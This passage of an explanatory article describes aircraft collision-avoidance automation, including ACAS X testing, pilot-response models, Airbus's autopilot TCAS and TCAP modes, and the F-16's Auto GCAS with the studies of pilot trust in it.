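In the FAA studies described earlier, ACAS X gave far fewer alerts than TCAS II and improved safety. According to Katz and colleagues, developers flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, then tested it for nine months in flights across the United States. The longer test led them to change the logic for traffic advisories and the software that tracks other aircraft.

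In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find the most likely ways for aircraft using prototypes of ACAS X to end up in a near collision. They also looked for encounters that the prototypes handled worse than TCAS and reported their findings to the developers.

Londner and Moss warn in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that simulations may underestimate collision risk if their pilots respond the same way to every kind of encounter. Real pilots are less likely to follow an advisory that reverses their current vertical direction, for example. If pilots fail to respond in just the encounters where an advisory matters most, a simulation that uses an average response rate will understate the risk.

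ACAS Xa is an approved but optional alternative to TCAS II. ICAO added it to its standards, and EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) proposed accepting it in Europe. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) has allowed airliners to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1 since March 2025, but no airliner was yet flying with ACAS Xa in January 2026.

### Pilots who weigh the order against what they see

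In ACAS X's pilot model, chance determines when a pilot responds. Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, instead modelled pilots who decide whether to follow an RA. From interviews, they identified three things that pilots care about, and combined them in a score that each simulated pilot tries to maximise:

score = α<sub>1</sub> log(δ + d) − α<sub>2</sub> |current vertical speed − chosen speed| − α<sub>3</sub> |ordered speed − chosen speed|

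Here d is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the encounter, and δ is a small constant. The first term rewards separation, and the logarithm makes extra distance count for more when the aircraft are close. The other terms penalise leaving the current path and departing from the RA. Avoiding a collision has the largest weight, and obeying TCAS has the smallest.

If a pilot in level flight is ordered to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, he incurs the second penalty by complying and the third by staying level. Since α<sub>2</sub> is larger than α<sub>3</sub>, he will stay level unless he expects the climb to increase the separation enough to make up the difference. A pilot who sees the other aircraft and thinks it will miss him may therefore ignore the RA, even though he wants to avoid a collision and has no objection to TCAS.

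Each pilot also has to predict what the other will do. The model uses "level-K" reasoning, in which people assume that others think one step less deeply than they do. A level-0 pilot roughly follows the TCAS instruction, with wide random variation. A level-1 pilot plans for a level-0 pilot in the other aircraft, and a level-2 pilot plans for a level-1 pilot. Lee and Wolpert put all their pilots at level 2. To represent someone looking for a good enough answer in a hurry, they had each pilot consider five possible vertical speeds, test them against ten imagined versions of the encounter and choose the best.

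In simulations of 1,800 encounters per setting, the average separation between aircraft fell faster when the pilots' own observations became less accurate than when TCAS's measurements did. Separation rose when pilots cared more about avoiding a collision or less about staying on course. Lee and Wolpert suggested that such models could help estimate the benefits of training. They also argued that a high false alarm rate is not necessarily harmful, because the harm depends on how pilots respond.

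These results show how the model behaves but don't measure how much real pilots would gain from better displays or training. Lee and Wolpert chose the weights by hand, gave every pilot the same ones and represented eyesight as random errors in the aircraft's position and movement. Each pilot could make only one decision. The simulation also excluded encounters with strengthened or reversed RAs, so it could not test the main improvement in version 7.1.

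The model also assumes that a pilot who flies the wrong vertical speed has chosen it. This assumption fits crews who rely on their eyes, but not those who try to follow an RA and climb too slowly. The model has no air traffic controller, so it cannot reproduce the conflict between a controller's instruction and an RA that crews faced at Yaizu and Überlingen.

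## Systems that fly the manoeuvre themselves

ACAS X allows for pilots who respond late or not at all, but a pilot still has to fly its resolution advisories (RAs). Two kinds of system already in service manoeuvre the aircraft even if the pilot does nothing, though the pilot can intervene. On many Airbus airliners, the autopilot can fly the RA. On several American fighter types, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

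### An autopilot that follows the RA

Airbus calls its function AP/FD TCAS, after the autopilot and the flight director, the bars on the pilot's main display that show how to steer. According to Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a traffic advisory (TA) arms the mode. The pilot flying calls "TCAS blue", the colour of an armed mode on the display, and makes sure the automatic thrust is on. When the RA comes, the mode engages and the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green band on the instrument. Once TCAS announces that the conflict is over, the aircraft returns towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute.

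During the RA, the pilot checks that the vertical speed reaches the green band. The pilot can also fly the manoeuvre by hand using the flight director bars, or switch off both the autopilot and the flight director and follow the ordinary manual procedure. If both were already off when the RA came, the bars reappear automatically, according to Botargues's *Airbus AP/FD TCAS Mode*.

According to the article *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, the autopilot starts the manoeuvre within 3 to 5 seconds, at 0.15 to 0.25 g. The slowest response in that range is gentler than the one TCAS's designers assumed pilots would make, but the autopilot's vertical speed is 200 feet per minute higher, which more than makes up for it. In a 35-second encounter with a "Climb" order, an autopilot that starts after 5 seconds at 0.15 g and settles at 1,700 feet per minute gains about 770 feet, compared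 with about 710 for the designers' assumed pilot.

This should remove the most common fault in the European radar data, a response in the right direction that is too weak. There is little direct evidence that it does, though. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of RAs. That figure measures the crews' confidence in the mode, not how accurately it flew. There were probably also few RAs, about 160 if the flights averaged eight hours and RAs were as frequent as in busy European airspace.

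The mode would not have settled the conflict between the controller's instruction and the RA at Yaizu or near Bern in 2011. The 747's captain disconnected his autopilot just before the RA, and the business jet's pilots switched theirs off at the TA. The flight director bars would therefore only have shown both crews the climb already given in the spoken alert. Any Airbus crew that prefers a controller's instruction can still disconnect and follow it. But if a startled pilot does nothing while the mode is engaged and the autopilot is on, the aircraft follows the RA, which it would not do under the manual procedure.

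All A350s and A380s have the function, and Airbus has fitted it by default to A330s since April 2012 and to the A320 family since February 2017. In September 2021 it was active on only about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft. Many of the others had the necessary equipment, so their airlines only had to activate the function.

In SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, European researchers proposed automatic responses for every aircraft with TCAS, because pilots do not often respond exactly as TCAS expects. The pilots' federation IFALPA recognised that such a mode avoids responses that are too strong or in the opposite direction to the RA, but wanted pilots to be able to fly the RA by hand as well. Neither method helps when TCAS gives no RA, and the automatic mode keeps the usual limits on RAs near the ground, so it would not have helped the jet over the Potomac.

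### Preventing unnecessary level-off orders

Airbus has a second function for the many "Level off" orders that go to crews who were about to level off anyway. In a typical case described by Botargues in *The Airbus TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP)*, one aircraft approaches its assigned level while another flies 1,000 feet beyond that level.

TCAP reduces the aircraft's vertical speed before TCAS issues a resolution advisory. If a TA comes when the aircraft is close to its target altitude, the autopilot or flight director begins the level-off earlier and at a lower vertical speed. If the level-off has already begun, TCAP reduces the vertical speed further.

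The alert thresholds show why this works. Suppose an airliner above 20,000 feet is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, and the two are also converging horizontally. The vertical part of the TA condition is met 48 seconds before the airliner would reach the other aircraft's altitude, when they are 2,400 feet apart vertically. The vertical part of the RA condition is met at 35 seconds, when they are 1,750 feet apart. The function therefore has about 13 seconds to act. To avoid an RA, the airliner must be climbing at less than about 1,700 feet per minute by the time it nears its level, because at that rate it would still need 35 seconds to climb the remaining 1,000 feet to the other aircraft's altitude.

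ICAO recommends that crews reduce their vertical speed by hand near the target level. TCAP does this automatically, and only when there is traffic. Airbus now fits it to all new aircraft. TCAP can only reduce the vertical speed of the aircraft that carries it, so it cannot prevent the RA if the other aircraft is the one climbing or descending too fast.

### Waiting until the last second

The F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS, yet its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that some pilots had been unconscious or otherwise unable to recover. Others got warnings so early and so often that they ignored them or switched them off. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

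The FAA VAIL Project divides the system into a monitor, which predicts collisions, and a controller, which flies the recovery. The monitor works continuously:

1. It finds the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial navigation.
2. It scans a stored terrain map ahead and builds a profile of the highest points.
3. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
4. If that path is about to touch the profile, it orders the recovery.

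The controller then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The test in step 4 applies to the escape path rather than the current flight path, so a pilot can dive straight at a hillside as long as the automatic manoeuvre could still avoid it.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid the collision. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and they would soon do so if it interrupted their attack runs. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

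The developers had pilots fly at terrain from many angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out what pilots would regard as a nuisance activation. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Burns said the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The developers set Auto GCAS to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot who knows where the ground is will therefore have pulled up already, so an activation usually means something is wrong.

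Lyons and colleagues call the time available for starting an automatic recovery the "nuisance budget". It starts when pilots would no longer object to a recovery and ends at the last moment when a full-performance recovery would still clear the ground. Earlier designers had defined nuisance by height above the ground, which works badly for a fast jet in a steep dive. Because the system waits before recovering, its predictions have to be very accurate. The developers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past.

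### Can the pilot overrule it?

An earlier F-16 test team let pilots override the automatic recovery at any time because pilots insisted on final authority. The team changed its mind after extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots, according to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. Mark Skoog, one of the engineers, said that "even the slightest override" in the wrong direction would take the aircraft below the minimum height.

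The pilots who most need the system are also the most likely to make such an input. A disoriented pilot in cloud may believe he is flying level when he is upside down and diving, and pulling back would then steepen the dive. But a system that nobody can stop would break the first requirement if its map or its estimate of the aircraft's position were wrong.

Pilots can still override the version in service or disable it. As the danger grows, two chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and an audible warning sounds before the recovery. A conscious pilot can pull harder than the computer does. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered well above the height the system would have reached alone.

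Air Combat Command reports that AFRL's tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That result alone is still consistent with a failure rate of about one in 560. It also came from planned tests, in which the navigation data were presumably good.

### The aircraft it saved and the ones it did not

In 2022, the Air Force credited the technology with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). This appears to be the latest total it has published. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* also reports that 12 F-16s were saved, along with the 13 pilots in them. The F-22's simpler, related system flies the same kind of recovery but triggers at a preset altitude and does not scan the terrain.

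These counts are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents. Many aircraft that get RAs would have missed each other anyway, but when Auto GCAS acts with half a second left, the aircraft is much less likely to have escaped without it. In 2016 a trainee from the Arizona Air National Guard's F-16 school lost consciousness in a hard turn and his jet dived towards the ground. The system levelled the wings and began to pull up, and he regained consciousness during the recovery. Pilots who lose consciousness this way are out for about 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, so a louder warning would not have helped him.

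Two F-16 pilots died in the last two months of 2014, just after the Air Force began installing Auto GCAS. Matthew LaCourse became disoriented during an intercept exercise and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. William Dubois lost his bearings while approaching a base in the Middle East. A pilot who knew both men, and whom Auto GCAS saved shortly afterwards, wrote that earlier installation might have prevented their deaths. The FAA VAIL Project's statement that the system has reduced the F-16's death rate from such accidents to zero can therefore apply only to aircraft that had it.

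Older F-16s waited longest because their analogue flight computers had no software to modify, so engineers had to add digital processors. The F-35 got the system in 2019, about five years earlier than planned. In May 2026 the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it on the F-16, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

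The US Navy took longer to accept the idea. One of its officials told Defense Daily that its Super Hornets had a good warning system that "does not take the stick from you". The Navy has since conceded in budget documents that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades (Aviation Week, *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides*, 2025). In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would install the system on Super Hornets and Growlers, their electronic warfare version.

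NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes ATAWS, a related system for the Marine Corps' older Hornets. It gives visual and audible warnings first and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. Because these aircraft have manual throttles, it can move the flight controls but cannot add power. Test crews flew 16 of their 64 flights solely to check for unwanted activations. The Navy planned to begin installing the system in early 2026.

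AFRL has also developed Auto ACAS, an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft. During training flights, fighters exchange data through pods under their wings, and the system coordinates their escape manoeuvres and flies them at the last moment. It chooses from nine manoeuvres, one of which is to lock the controls on the present path until the danger has passed. TCAS relies on each crew to carry out its own half of the solution, whereas Auto ACAS flies both halves if both aircraft carry the pods. Engineers then had to combine Auto ACAS with Auto GCAS so that neither would fly a jet into the danger the other was avoiding.

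### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had repeatedly seen it work, could tell from the chevrons when it was about to act, and recognised the wings-level pull-up as what they would have done themselves.

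Test pilots know a new system unusually well, so the researchers also followed operational F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021) summarised the results in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |
| Activation rate | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |

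The activation rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors had made them unsure of it. Some units flew with it switched off. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots nevertheless tended to blame faults on hardware, that activations did not damage the system's reputation, and that reports of saved lives improved it.

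The turning point was the video of the trainee who had lost consciousness, which had become "kind of legendary" among pilots by the third year. Training also helped. Instructors had pilots use PARS, a function that flies the same recovery on request, so many had felt the manoeuvre before they needed it. A new kind of nuisance activation worried pilots in the second year, but by the third they understood it and expected a fix.

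The study had no comparison group, and the number of participants fell by more than a third. Pilots who disliked the system may have been less willing to take part by the end. Training, software and experience also changed at the same time, so the study could not separate their effects, but the pilots' explanations are consistent with the late trigger having had a large effect. F-16 pilots can also watch a recording that shows the ground approaching, whereas airline pilots who follow an RA seldom find out whether it was needed.

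Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expected the system to save them, and might use the chevrons to judge how low they could go. Ho and colleagues also thought the chevrons might change how pilots flew. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at ground targets). This may have made strafing safer, but the designers had assumed pilots would fly as before.

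### Bad data, lost skill and hard pulls

An automatic system responds to wrong data just as it does to correct data. The false TCAS alerts near Washington in March 2025 could have triggered automatic manoeuvres if they had included RAs and the Airbus mode had been on. But a pilot flying manually is also required to follow an RA, and usually cannot tell within seconds that it is false. Automation therefore adds little risk in such cases, provided the crew can disconnect it.

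For Auto GCAS the objection is more serious, because a mistaken 5 g pull could send a jet into another in its formation. Some units switched the system off for formation flying. Auto GCAS also depends on knowing the aircraft's position, and navigation data can fail at night or in bad weather. In December 2020 an F-16 pilot died on a night training flight in Michigan after his GPS had degraded and he had begun to realign his navigation system in the air (Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*). Three years later another F-16 crashed off South Korea after its navigation system and the backup failed in bad weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). Its pilot ejected safely. Neither crash is evidence of a fault in Auto GCAS, but the system would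 have had little reliable position data in either case.

The worry about lost skill is well founded for flying in general but carries less weight for RAs. An American safety committee for private and business aviation warned in November 2026 that overreliance on the autopilot and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal terrain accidents (Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). But a typical pilot gets an RA only about every nine years, and so has hardly any skill from real encounters to lose. Pilots still need to practise the manual response in the simulator, because the automatic mode may be out of service or missing from the next aircraft they fly. Airbus recommends training for both the automatic and the manual response.

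Concern about injuring passengers is a reason to favour the Airbus mode. The injuries near Yaizu came from a violent push at the last moment. If the autopilot acts half a minute earlier, changing the vertical acceleration by at most 0.25 g, the pilot is much less likely to need such a push.

An airliner could not copy the F-16's recovery because its structure is typically designed for 2.5 g and its passengers may not be wearing seat belts. A fighter pulling 5 g accelerates upwards at 4 g and rises 200 feet in about 1.8 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to build up the pull. An airliner pulling 2 g needs about 3.5 seconds. The system would have to start the recovery earlier, when the pilots might still be planning to turn away, so it would intervene unnecessarily more often. Engineers cited by NLR saw no reason why airliners could not have similar technology. Burns was more cautious about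 heavy aircraft, saying a loaded transport might do better to turn away from a mountain than to climb over it.

An override also lets pilots make the error that the system is meant to correct. The captain near Mount Salak switched off his terrain warnings while there was still time to climb, and he might have switched off an automatic recovery for the same reason.

### Responsibility when the autopilot flies

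Regulators have accepted automatic control most readily for cases where the pilot is incapacitated. In September 2026 the FAA and EASA approved an emergency system for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engined turboprop. In such cases, the system chooses an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands the aircraft (Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). More than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin's Autoland system by October, but it had landed an aircraft in a real emergency only once, according to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. These approvals do not settle whether a conscious pilot or the automation should have control when the two conflict.

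For RAs in Europe, the existing rule makes the pilot responsible for the response even when the autopilot flies it. An Airbus captain who disconnects the autopilot to follow a controller's contrary instruction breaks that rule, unless following the RA would have endangered the aircraft. A captain who leaves the autopilot on is harder to blame if it responds wrongly, because he has followed the manufacturer's procedure. The manufacturer would probably face more of the claims. Spanish courts have already held the companies behind TCAS liable for the Überlingen collision, although pilots were flying both aircraft by hand.
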